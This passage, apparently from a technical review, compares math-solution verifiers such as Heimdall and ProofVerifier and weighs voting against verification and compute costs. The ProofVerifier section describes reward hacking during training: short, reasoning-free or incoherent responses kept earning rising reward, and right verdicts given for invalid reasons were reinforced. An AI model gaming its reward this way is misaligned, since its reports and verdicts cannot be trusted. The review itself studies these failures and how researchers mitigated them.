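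Shi and Jin used DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as solvers but report no test of either as a prompted judge, so it is unknown whether Heimdall beat the best prompted judges of its time. GPT-5, released a few months later, solved 95.0% of AIME 2025. Running GPT-5 once per problem and comparing its answer with each solution's would come within about a point of the accuracy Heimdall reached by voting among dozens of verdicts. GPT-5 may have seen the problems in training, but models have improved so much since then that final-answer problems at this level no longer show whether a trained verifier is worth having. Later comparisons, such as the one between Shanghai AI Laboratory's verifier and GPT-5.5, use proofs.

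### Solutions by stronger solvers

Heimdall learned from one solver's mistakes, so Shi and Jin tested whether it could also judge other solvers' work. They used solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 64 solutions per problem and 16 verdicts per solution. Heimdall's accuracy was 90.1% on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 89.9% on Gemini's. Shi and Jin call this close to its accuracy on the original solver's solutions and conclude that Heimdall generalizes.

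The two figures are almost equal, but Heimdall's advantage over approving every solution differs between them. DeepSeek-R1 solves 70% to 75% of AIME 2025, so Heimdall did at least 15 points better than it would have by approving everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves 87.5% in Balunovic and colleagues' test, so Heimdall's advantage there is only 2.4 points.

Heimdall's 89.9% accuracy on Gemini's solutions doesn't show whether it mostly accepted wrong solutions or rejected correct ones. If Gemini's pass rate was the same in Shi and Jin's sample, Heimdall may have accepted every correct solution and caught only about one wrong solution in five, or caught every wrong solution and rejected about 12% of the correct ones. The truth probably lies between these extremes, but Shi and Jin give no separate error rates for this test. The first possibility is more worrying, and it would fit the finding by Zhou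 and colleagues that verifiers miss more of the errors that strong solvers make.

Shi and Jin feared that the many second thoughts in Gemini's responses would confuse Heimdall, so they had another language model summarize the responses and gave Heimdall the summaries to judge. This may have made the task easier or harder, because a summary can leave out a faulty step or make an argument look tidier than it was.

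### Errors that voting can't remove

Majority voting helps when the verifier is only occasionally wrong about a solution, but makes things worse when it is wrong more often than right. The table shows how often the majority verdict on one solution is correct, assuming the verdicts are independent.

| Chance that one verdict is right | 3 votes | 15 votes | 63 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
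| 60% | 65% | 79% | 95% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% | 5% |

On AIME 2024, voting reduced Heimdall's error rate from 5.5% to about 2.5%. The remaining errors are on solutions like those in the last row, where more votes only make the wrong verdict more certain. Shi and Jin describe these errors as a bias in the model that more computation can't remove.

A majority vote treats a solution that 33 of 64 verdicts accepted the same as one that all 64 accepted. Shi and Jin therefore also averaged the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1, and used the AUC to measure how well it ranks solutions. The AUC is the chance that a random correct solution has a higher score than a random wrong one. The AUC also improved with more verdicts and then levelled off. But averaging can't correct the score of a solution that Heimdall nearly always misjudges.

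Shi and Jin compared the solver's pass rate on each problem with the number of times Heimdall misjudged its solutions, and found that these persistent errors were not always on the hardest problems. On one fairly easy problem, with a pass rate of 67%, Heimdall misjudged 17 of 64 solutions. Accepting all 64 without reading them would have produced 21 errors, only four more.

For the problem about x₂₀₂₅, by contrast, the solver found the correct answer only once in 256 attempts, and Heimdall recognized that solution as correct.

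Zhou and colleagues' results suggest why pass rates are a poor guide. How often their verifiers rejected wrong solutions had no predictable relationship with problem difficulty, although how often they accepted correct ones did. An easy problem with one tempting mistake can produce many wrong solutions that all look sound. Shi and Jin don't describe the mistakes behind the 17 errors, so it is unclear whether this was such a case.

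Shi and Jin did find a pattern in another group of failures. When they used Heimdall to choose among 256 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, four problems had only one correct solution among the 256. Heimdall found it for the x₂₀₂₅ problem but missed it for the other three, which all involve spatial reasoning. Shi and Jin attribute the misses to the model Heimdall was trained from, which they say isn't good at such problems, and they expect a better starting model to fix this.

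Three problems are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. Balunovic and colleagues found that models have trouble visualizing geometric constructions and mostly solve geometry problems by assigning coordinates and calculating. This can work quite well, as the solver got 54.6% of geometry problems right across several competitions, close to its 56.5% in algebra. It did worst in combinatorics, at 42.2%. So the weakness may appear mainly where coordinates don't help, such as in counting the ways to arrange objects in a grid.

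Missing diagrams could also play a part. Zhu and colleagues report that AIME scores differ by up to 3.9 points between versions of the data that handle figures differently, and that models usually do better with full descriptions of the figures. Shi and Jin don't specify which version they used.

### Ten olympiad proofs

Shi and Jin tested whether Heimdall's skill at checking final answers extends to proofs, using ten proof problems from the 2024 and 2025 mathematical olympiads of several countries. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote one proof for each, and Heimdall judged whether every step was correct. Experts then assessed both the proofs and Heimdall's checks.

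The experts found two proofs correct and eight wrong. Heimdall accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the wrong ones, so nine of its ten verdicts were right. It accepted the remaining wrong proof, a false positive that Shi and Jin call a "false-negative", counting an undetected error as a negative result.

With ten proofs, the 95% confidence interval for Heimdall's accuracy runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. The interval for the share of wrong proofs it rejects is about 47% to 99.7%. A judge that rejected every proof would have been right about eight of the ten. Shi and Jin didn't give the proofs to o1-mini or any other prompted judge, so the trial can't show that training improved Heimdall's accuracy.

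The choice of proofs probably made the task easier, too. Shi and Jin left out geometry because the solver is bad at it, but geometry is also where Heimdall does worst. And since the solver fails on eight out of ten problems, some of its mistakes are likely to be glaring. Proofs by a stronger solver would have been harder to check.

The content of Heimdall's checks is more encouraging than its score. Experts read the checks, and Shi and Jin report that Heimdall could point out most errors and unproven assumptions, sometimes by testing a claim on examples. This matters because its training reward never depended on finding a faulty step.

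Heimdall had trouble with assumptions that a proof never states. If a solver writes "the function is continuous" without justification, the verifier can question that sentence. If the solver only uses a step that would fail for a discontinuous function, the verifier has to detect the unstated assumption itself. Final-answer training does little to teach this. Shi and Jin suggest adding proofs to the training data, and say the challenge is producing them in large numbers.

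### Auditing a synthetic dataset

Shi and Jin also tried using Heimdall to check training data from NuminaMath, an open collection of 860,000 mathematics problems with solutions, some of them written by language models. They randomly sampled 8,192 of its 62,108 synthetic items at the level of American high-school competitions and had Heimdall judge each one eight times. They then added up the verdicts to give each item a score from 0 to 8.

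This differs from the AIME test because the problems can be faulty. In one item, a rabbit starts at (2, 3) on a board that stretches from (0, 0) to (6, 5) and jumps one unit at a time in a random direction until it reaches an edge. The task is to find the probability that it ends on the top or bottom edge. The correct answer, 4/7, isn't among the five options. The solution treats (2, 4) as a point on the top edge, though it is one unit below, and arrives at 17/24, which is one of the options. Heimdall identified this mistake and gave the verdict 0.

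Shi and Jin report that Heimdall labeled nearly half of the sample "incorrect with a high confidence". They checked ten random items with a score of 0 by hand, agreed with Heimdall on all ten, and concluded that nearly half of the data is flawed.

Ten correct rejections out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. If Heimdall rejected half of the items and 69% of those rejections were correct, about a third of the sample would be flawed, which would still make it a very poor dataset. NuminaMath's developers had separately found that this synthetic data slightly hurt the models they trained on it, and planned to remove it. Their finding supports the conclusion that the data is bad, but doesn't show how much of it is wrong.

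Shi and Jin checked none of the items that Heimdall accepted, so how many errors it missed is unknown. These errors matter most to someone cleaning a dataset, because the accepted items stay in it. If Heimdall missed many, the flawed share could be well above half. Checking a few dozen items with a score of 8 would have given a first estimate.

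## Using Heimdall to choose among many solutions, and what it costs

Shi and Jin also used Heimdall to solve problems. A solver writes many solutions to a problem, Heimdall judges each one, and a selection rule uses those judgments to pick the final answer. How much this helps depends on the rule and on how well the solver would have done if it had used all the computing power itself.

### Majority voting and the best average verdict

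Majority voting picks the most common final answer among the solutions, so it needs no verifier. This usually works because correct solutions agree, while mistakes lead to many different answers. It fails when the solver reaches one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, and sampling more solutions then makes that wrong answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on one set of hard science problems, a vote among 64 attempts by a small Qwen model did very slightly worse than a single attempt.

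A verifier is useful mainly on problems like these. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), when most solutions were correct, voting picked the right answer at least 99% of the time and a verifier added nothing.

The obvious way to use a verifier is best-of-N with repeated verdicts. Heimdall judges every solution several times, and the solution with the highest average verdict wins, however rare its answer is. But a wrong solution can win by luck. If a verifier accepts one wrong solution in ten, about ten of 100 wrong solutions judged once each will get a perfect score. Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers had a similar problem with very large samples.

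### Pessimistic Verification

Shi and Jin's own rule, Pessimistic Verification, combines the two signals. They treat the choice as a gambling problem. Each distinct answer is a slot machine, and each verdict on a solution with that answer is a pull of the lever that pays 1 or 0. A machine that paid out on its only pull may just have been lucky, so the rule subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the pulls add up. The score of answer i is

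rᵢ − α × ln(NM) / (NᵢM + 1),

and the answer with the highest score wins. Here

- N is the number of solutions to the problem
- M is the number of verdicts on each solution
- Nᵢ is the number of solutions that reach answer i
- rᵢ is the average of all the verdicts on those Nᵢ solutions
- ln is the natural logarithm
- α sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the solver writes 16 solutions, Heimdall judges each one once, and α is 0.1. Ten solutions reach answer A, one reaches answer B, and the other five each reach a different answer. Heimdall rejects those five.

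| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions reaching it | 10 | 1 |
| Solutions approved | 9 | 1 |
| Average verdict | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Penalty | 0.1 × 2.77 / 11 = 0.025 | 0.1 × 2.77 / 2 = 0.139 |
| Score | 0.875 | 0.861 |

Pessimistic Verification picks A. The plain average for each answer would pick B, based on a single verdict. Best-of-N, which ranks individual solutions regardless of their answers, would leave nine solutions for A tied with one for B.

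The result is close and depends on α. Shi and Jin used 0.1 and don't explain why, but B would win if α were below about 0.088. At α = 0 the rule is the plain average, and when α is very large the penalty outweighs the verdicts and the rule becomes majority voting.

More verdicts can also reverse the choice. If Heimdall judged every solution 64 times, always accepted B's solution and still accepted A's 90% of the time, B would win by 0.989 to 0.899. The formula treats the 64 verdicts on one solution like single verdicts on 64 different solutions, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same model judging the same text. A wrong solution that Heimdall keeps accepting can therefore beat a right answer that it sometimes rejects.

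A later rule for proofs, which accepts a proof only if every verification pass accepts it, is also called pessimistic verification but works differently.

### Results on AIME 2025

Shi and Jin tested the rules on AIME 2025 with the solver from Heimdall's training.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.2% |
| Majority voting, many solutions | 70% |
| Pessimistic Verification, 16 times the compute of one attempt | 70.0% |
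| Pessimistic Verification, 256 solutions with 64 verdicts each | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice among 256 solutions | 93.3% |

The best result is 25 right answers on only 30 problems, compared with 21 for majority voting. A perfect selection rule would get 28, because the solver never found the right answer to the other two problems.

Choosing with Heimdall gets three fewer problems right than a perfect choice would. These are the spatial problems described earlier, where only one of the 256 solutions was correct. The penalty for rare answers is unlikely to explain the misses, because with 64 verdicts it lowers the score of an answer that appears once by only 0.015. Unless the scores were nearly tied, Heimdall must have rated a wrong answer higher than the correct one.

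Pessimistic Verification did better than best-of-N when each solution had few verdicts, as expected of a rule that guards against luck. The difference shrank as verdicts were added, but returned when there were many solutions. Shi and Jin attribute its return to grouping solutions by answer. Solutions in a group can use different methods or wording, so the group's average depends less on Heimdall's verdicts on any one of them.

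They also tried a variant of majority voting that adds little computation. It divides each answer's votes by the average length of its solutions, because correct solutions tend to be shorter. This helped when there were few solutions, but it also levelled off at 70%.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the solver, 64 solutions per problem and 16 verdicts per solution, the score was 93.0%. Gemini solved 87.5% in one attempt in Balunovic and colleagues' test, so the extra solutions and verdicts raised the score by less than two problems.

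### Why proofs need another method

Grouping doesn't work for proofs, because every proof of a theorem ends with the same statement. Putting them all in one group would leave nothing to choose between. If each proof is its own group, Nᵢ is always 1, every proof has the same penalty, and Pessimistic Verification becomes best-of-N, which relies on the verifier alone.

One current system still picks the solution with the best average score, but only at the last stage. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, a verifier guides the search for a proof and leaves up to three finalists. A judge then scores each finalist 48 times on a scale from 0 to 7, and the proof with the highest mean wins. Three finalists require 144 scores, whereas judging 256 proofs 64 times each would require more than 16,000.

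Another option is to compare proofs in pairs. Comparing every pair among 256 proofs takes 32,640 comparisons, but a knockout tournament takes only 255. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses a knockout to shortlist proofs, which a judge then scores. For coding and other tasks, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach, comparing every candidate with just a few early leaders.

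Comparing solutions isn't clearly better than scoring them. Singh and Li (2026), in *V1*, found that comparing raised accuracy by up to 10% on code and mathematics with final answers. But for proofs, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that scores from its own grader picked better proofs than either kind of tournament.

### Counting the calls

With N solutions to a problem and M verdicts on each, the two models write N × (M + 1) responses per problem. Heimdall's best result used 256 solutions with 64 verdicts on each, which is 256 × 65 = 16,640 long responses per problem, or about half a million for the whole exam. Majority voting among the same solutions uses 256 responses per problem, so getting four more problems right took 65 times as many responses.

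In Heimdall's favour, voting had already levelled off, so no number of extra votes would have solved those four problems. Heimdall also did well on a small compute budget, reaching 70.0% with a 16-fold budget. Shi and Jin don't say how they divided that budget, but if every response counts once, it would cover eight solutions with one verdict each.

The researchers also looked for the best way to divide each compute budget between generating solutions and verifying them. As the budget grows, the number of solutions and the number of verifications per solution should both rise, but the number of solutions should rise more often, because the right answer to a hard problem is rare and Heimdall can't pick an answer that the solver hasn't found.

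### Voting against verifying at equal compute

Comparing two methods on the same set of solutions, as Shi and Jin do in their main chart, ignores the cost of the verdicts. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave both methods the same compute instead. They measured the cost of S solutions with V verdicts each as

S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a verdict, including its reasoning, relative to a solution. In their main experiment the verdicts were up to twice as long as the solutions, so a solution with 32 verdicts cost as much as 65 solutions without any. The table shows how much more compute the verifier needed than voting, first to equal it and then to achieve a clear improvement. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

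| Model and problems | Verifier | To equal voting | To beat voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | trained | 8× | 128× for 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | trained | 64× | 512× for 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | trained | 16× | 256× for nearly double the score |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted | 4× | 64× for 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | prompted | not stated | 256× for 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4× | 16× for 2.5% |

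Voting beat the verifier at small budgets in every case. At large budgets, voting had stopped improving and the verifier did better. The verifier helped most on hard problems. According to the curves Singhi and colleagues fitted for Llama-3.1-8B, a tenfold increase in budget should go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts per solution. This agrees with Shi and Jin's advice to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of verdicts per solution.

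These multiples probably overstate how much compute a verifier like Heimdall needs. Singhi and colleagues picked the single highest-scoring solution, without grouping solutions by answer, and trained their verifiers to imitate GPT-4o's checks. Even so, a trained Llama-3.1-8B verifier matched the accuracy of the same model with only a prompt while using as little as one-sixteenth of the compute.

### A cheaper verifier that only gives a score

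*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares Heimdall with a much smaller verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads a solution once and outputs a number without writing any reasoning. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues trained it to score correct solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. Like Shi and Jin, they left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong.

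When the small verifier was used alone to choose among 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, the solution it scored highest was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. But Pessimistic Verification reached 69.1% using the small verifier's scores in place of Heimdall's verdicts. Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5 after testing several values on separate problems. They argue that Heimdall can use a smaller α because its verdicts are more reliable.

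Scoring 32 solutions with the small verifier added only 2% to the compute the solver had used to write them. Getting one Heimdall verdict on each added about 155%. At equal compute, the small verifier was better than Heimdall with one verdict per solution at every number of solutions tested, up to 128. Heimdall did best with two verdicts per solution, and overtook the small verifier at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per problem. By the reported compute figures, that is enough to write and score about 35 solutions with the small verifier, or eight or nine with two Heimdall verdicts each. So Heimdall becomes the better choice at a compute budget that is fairly modest for a hard problem but large for everyday questions.

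Measured in time on a single GPU, the crossover came at 22.5 minutes per problem. Montgomery and colleagues emphasize the small verifier's 15.3-point lead at 13.8 minutes, which is misleading because, by their timings, Heimdall has only one solution at that point. The solver has just enough time to write it and Heimdall to check it twice, while the small verifier can choose among 16 solutions. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall has four solutions, the lead is 2.8 points.

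### Evidence from 2026

More recent studies mostly use models that are prompted, not trained, to judge solutions. They suggest that the best split of compute between generating and judging solutions varies too much for a fixed rule. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used existing verdicts by eight language models on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B to compare one verdict per solution with the majority of nine. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the extra verdicts changed the share of problems solved by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, they raised it by 1.2 points with four solutions per problem and by 4.8 points with 64.

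The difference comes from how many of the judges make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong solutions were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote makes such errors more likely, and it raised the acceptance of wrong solutions by 5% but of correct ones by only 3%. On GPQA, it lowered the acceptance of wrong solutions by a quarter.

Those gains don't include the compute used for the extra verdicts. Iyengar also compared strategies at fixed compute budgets, counting each verdict as the same amount of compute as a solution. On MATH-500, one verdict per solution was on average within 0.1 points of the best split between solutions and verdicts, while nine fell 1.7 points short. On GPQA, one verdict fell 2.6 points short and nine fell 3.8 short, so the best number was usually between one and nine.

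Compute used to verify solutions could instead let the solver reason for longer at the start. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) reports that longer initial reasoning was the better use of compute on its mathematics problems.

A system that may decline to answer can use either votes or checks to decide which answers to give. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite each GPQA solution as a chain of small steps and check every step. The system answered 35% of the time, and 87.6% of those answers were right. Voting among eight solutions used about as many output tokens, and 82.9% of its answers were right at the same 35% answer rate. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 points, so the test was too small to show which method was better.

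The most favourable recent result for verification comes from a method that makes few verifier calls. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters write four solutions to each problem. If the answers disagreed, gpt-oss-120b compared one solution for each answer in a single call and picked the best. Compared with majority voting, this raised accuracy by 5.6 points on grade-school problems, 9.6 on MATH-500 and 12.7 on Indian engineering entrance questions, and used 21%, 49% and 69% more tokens respectively. The gains were similar on the half of the problems that gpt-oss-120b had not helped to vet.

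Agrawal and colleagues also calculated that, on the grade-school problems, overturning a three-to-one majority made sense only if the verifier was at least 32 times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.90 has a ratio of only 9.5. With a structured checking prompt, gpt-oss-120b reached 47.5. When the small solvers checked their own work, the ratio was only 1.6, and their accuracy fell below that of voting.

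They didn't test voting with the same total compute, but a few more votes would probably not have closed the gap, since the fourth solution had added at most 1.4 points. They also didn't have gpt-oss-120b solve the original problems itself, which is a more serious omission because it may well have scored higher that way than by choosing among the small models' answers.

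## ProofVerifier: why training on right-or-wrong verdicts becomes unstable

A program could label Heimdall's training data by comparing final answers, but labelling a proof requires reading it. Thirteen human judges graded more than 5,000 model-written proofs in four weeks for *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). All of them were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it.

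In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Peking University used language models for most of the labelling. They collected 20,904 labelled proofs with less than 100 hours of human checking, and estimate that labelling them all by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours. They used the proofs to train verifiers with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all called ProofVerifier.

### Labels by agreement and audit

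The problems come from OlympiadBench, the USA Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an American university competition. Official solutions supplied correct proofs, and an olympiad class supplied some student work that two coaches had marked. Four language models then produced many more, mainly by writing proofs from scratch, rephrasing existing ones, or filling in a passage removed from an existing one.

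Each method tends to produce its own kind of error. Proofs written from scratch may cite a theorem that doesn't exist, or prove only one direction of an "if and only if" statement. Filled-in passages more often skip a condition that the argument needs. Rephrased proofs are usually correct, but occasionally contain a mistake within a long stretch of sound reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. Yang and colleagues kept a proof only if all five judgments agreed. They then sorted the proofs into 30 slices by problem source, solver and method, and had people check up to 36 proofs from each. They kept a slice only if people agreed with at least 90% of the models' labels. Eighteen slices passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%.

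The audit was badly needed, because in the 12 slices that failed, people agreed with only 189 of the 261 unanimous labels they checked (72%). They found no fatal error in about 42% of the proofs that all five judgments had rejected. They may have missed errors in some of these proofs, since most disagreements between Dekoninck and colleagues' judges arose because one judge had overlooked an error. But those judges were each wrong only about 5% of the time, so missed errors are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement with the labels.

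The labels that passed are probably somewhat less than 94.3% accurate. On average, only 22 unanimous labels per slice were checked, and a slice whose labels are really 85% right has roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching 90% on a sample of that size.

Filtering by agreement also removes difficult cases. Seven of the eleven slices with filled-in passages failed the audit, compared with two of the ten written from scratch, so the training set lost many of its subtler errors. If all three models miss an error, the proof is either thrown out with its slice or kept with the label "correct". In the slices that passed, about 5% of the unanimously accepted proofs were wrong, and training rewards the verifier for accepting such proofs.

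The labels are also easy to guess from style. Two-thirds of the training proofs are correct, including every official solution and 89% of the rephrased proofs. Over a fifth of the incorrect proofs are artificial, such as very short proofs or refusals to answer. A verifier could therefore do quite well by accepting whatever is written like an official solution. This resembles the shortcut of judging by problem difficulty, which Shi and Jin filtered Heimdall's data to remove.

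### One bit for thousands of words

Yang and colleagues trained ProofVerifier with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of a whole response rather than of each token. For each proof, the model writes eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens. Each response gets a single reward at the end, which depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. They had also tried first training the model to imitate the labelling models' written checks, but its reasoning got worse, probably because it copied quirks of style.

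Heimdall's reward also depended only on whether the verdict was right, but a proof verifier can't find the right verdict by re-solving the problem and comparing answers. A verifier that guesses at random between the two verdicts is rewarded half the time. When the guess is correct, training reinforces every token of the response as strongly as it would a careful analysis with the same verdict.

In some runs, accuracy suddenly fell, response length changed sharply, and the text became repetitive and incoherent. This often happened within 5 to 10 training steps of the first malformed responses. In one malformed response that Yang and colleagues print, the model goes back and forth about the format of its verdict, asserts that the fourth step "has incorrect derivation" without explaining why, and rejects the proof. The proof was wrong, so this response would count as a success under a reward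 based only on the verdict.

They suspect that such rewards cause the collapse, but this can't be the full explanation. Guesses are right less often than careful checks, so training over many proofs should discourage them, except where careful checking does no better than chance. Before training, the 8B model rejected only about 44% of the wrong proofs in the team's test set, so it would have done better on those proofs by always claiming to find an error. But that habit would be heavily penalized on correct proofs, so it could increase the total reward only if the model had some other clue to which proofs were wrong. The writing style may provide one.

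### Why response length matters

Yang and colleagues also link the collapses to how training weights responses of different lengths. Suppose the verifier accepts one proof in a 1,000-token response and rejects another in a 9,000-token response. GRPO-like weighting gives both responses the same total weight, while DAPO-like weighting gives every token the same weight, so the longer response has nine times the total weight of the shorter one. ProofVerifier uses a 60:40 mix of the two methods.

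| Weighting | Short response's share | Long response's share | Weight per token, short to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-like | 50% | 50% | 9 to 1 |
| DAPO-like | 10% | 90% | 1 to 1 |
| Mixed | about 30% | about 70% | about 4 to 1 |

This matters because the length of a response depends on its verdict. There is little to write about a proof with no errors, while a rejection can list several errors and suggest repairs. GRPO-like weighting therefore favours learning from short acceptances, while DAPO-like weighting favours learning from long rejections.

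In the team's experiments, GRPO-like weighting led to very short responses, some with almost no reasoning. The reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the problem. DAPO-like weighting led to increasingly padded responses. Mixing the two weightings avoided both problems.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests another reason for the shrinking. Under GRPO-like weighting, training changes a token's probability more when the response is short, raising it if the response was right and lowering it if it was wrong. So responses tend to shrink when the model is usually right and grow when it is usually wrong. The 8B model was already right about 72% of the time before training, so we would expect its responses to shrink. The bias is stronger in GSPO than in GRPO, partly because GSPO's limit applies to whole responses and so blocks many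 more tokens.

*λ-GRPO* (2025) criticizes both standard weightings as rules of thumb that can't adapt to the task, and has the model learn the weights instead. ProofVerifier's mix is fixed too, so it may need retuning for other data.

### The fluency judge

To keep malformed responses from being reinforced, Yang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, check each response for repetitive or incoherent text, without assessing the mathematics. This fluency judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of responses in one stretch of training. With the judge and the mixed weighting, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps, and accuracy on unseen proofs rose along with the reward.

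Yang and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and report true positive and true negative rates of about 96%. A true negative rate of 96% would normally mean that the judge flagged about 4% of the sound responses, but that is more responses than it flagged in total. They may mean that 96% of the flagged responses were malformed and 96% of the unflagged ones were fine. In that case, the judge missed at least twice as many malformed responses as it caught.

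A fluent response can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In one of the team's examples, two players take turns writing S or O in a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to complete SOS wins. The task is to prove that the second player can always win. In the proof, she sets a trap of two S's with two empty squares between them, because whoever writes in either square lets the opponent complete SOS. But the proof never shows that she can always set this trap.

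The 8B model accepted this proof before training and rejected it afterwards. The reward reinforced the valid objection in its later response, that a trap may not always be possible, but it also reinforced two invalid ones. These were that the proof never defines "trap", though it does, and that the lack of calculations "implies mathematical insight is missing".

The same thing happens outside mathematics, in models trained to choose the better of two responses. *R-Align* (2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for a right choice justified with unsound reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) attributes this to training on the choice alone, and *Judging the Justification* (2026) still treated it as unsolved in October. DeepSeekMath-V2, covered later, rewards a proof verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict.

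### Accuracy at home and away

The team's own test set has 238 human-labelled proofs of 51 problems, including proofs on which the labelling models had disagreed. The team also tested ProofVerifier on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC) and on ProofBench, the 435 proofs that experts graded for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. The OPC scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and GPT-5 come from Dekoninck and colleagues, who used their own prompt.

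| Judge | Own test set | OPC | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model before training | 71.6% | 70.8% | 59.3% |
| ProofVerifier-8B | 76.8% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| ProofVerifier-14B | 79.0% | 77.4% | 68.5% |
| ProofVerifier-32B | 82.4% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5% | 82.7% | – |
| o3 | – | 83.1% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 89.3% | – |
| Best constant verdict | 59.2% | 63.4% | over 70% |

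On the team's own test set, all three verifiers beat both prompted judges. The 8B verifier leads GPT-5-mini by only about five proofs, but the 32B verifier's lead is much larger. But on OPC, Gemini 2.5 Flash is slightly ahead of the 32B verifier, which it trailed by eight points on the team's test, and GPT-5 is eight points ahead. Dekoninck and colleagues put a lot of work into their prompt, which may explain part of the reversal. All these prompted judges date from 2025, so current models would probably widen the gap.

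The results on ProofBench look even worse, because a judge that rejected every proof would be more accurate than all three verifiers. Yang and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks, 7 out of 7, and even the strongest solvers scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. Training raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points, but this doesn't show whether the verifiers became better at telling good proofs from bad or just stricter.

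Yang and colleagues' own test gives a better idea of what changed in the 8B verifier. They sorted the test's 97 wrong proofs by type of error.

| Error | Share of wrong proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Gap in the logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented result | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

Overall, TNR rose from about 44% to 57%. Given the accuracy figures, this implies that TPR stayed at about 90%, so training made the verifier better at catching errors without making it reject more correct proofs. But it still accepts more than two in five wrong proofs, and no type of error is close to solved. If only 5% of a solver's proofs were correct, about nine in ten of the proofs the verifier accepted would be wrong.

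The closest comparison is OPC-R1-8B, which Dekoninck and colleagues trained from the same 8B model with GRPO on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it scored 82.0% on OPC, well above ProofVerifier-8B, but only 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' own test set, seven points below the untrained model. ProofVerifier-8B gained about five points on both. Training on the human labels helped much more on similar proofs, but training on ProofVerifier's larger and more varied dataset improved results on both test sets. The two teams' standards may also differ. Yang and colleagues' labelling prompt rejects a proof if its final expression could be simplified further, while Dekoninck and colleagues specify which small omissions to allow.

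ProofVerifier is sensitive to how a proof is written. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite the test proofs in other styles while keeping their logic. ProofVerifier-8B's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.5% on textbook-style proofs, 67.5% on proofs styled like research articles and 58.2% on terse proofs like those on mathematics forums. They stress that ProofVerifier-8B beat the untrained model in each style, by 1.5 to 3.3 points. But on the forum-style proofs, accepting every proof would have been just as accurate, if the original labels still apply. Some may not, since shortening a correct proof can make it incomplete.

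### What the variety of the data contributes

Yang and colleagues also retrained the 8B verifier on less varied data for the same number of steps. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points with proofs from only one solver, by 3.9 with problems from only one source, and by 6.9 with only rephrased proofs, which put it below the untrained model. They conclude that varied methods of writing proofs matter most. But nearly nine in ten rephrased proofs are correct, so the verifier trained on them could earn most of its reward by accepting every proof. Balancing correct and incorrect proofs would have separated the effect of this skew from the effect of less variety.

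They also used ProofVerifier-8B to choose among 48 proofs for each of 18 recent competition problems. It chose better proofs than the untrained model and did about as well as the commercial models they compared it with. The problems had been selected to be neither too easy nor too hard, and 18 are too few to rank judges that perform similarly.

### Beating the models that made the labels

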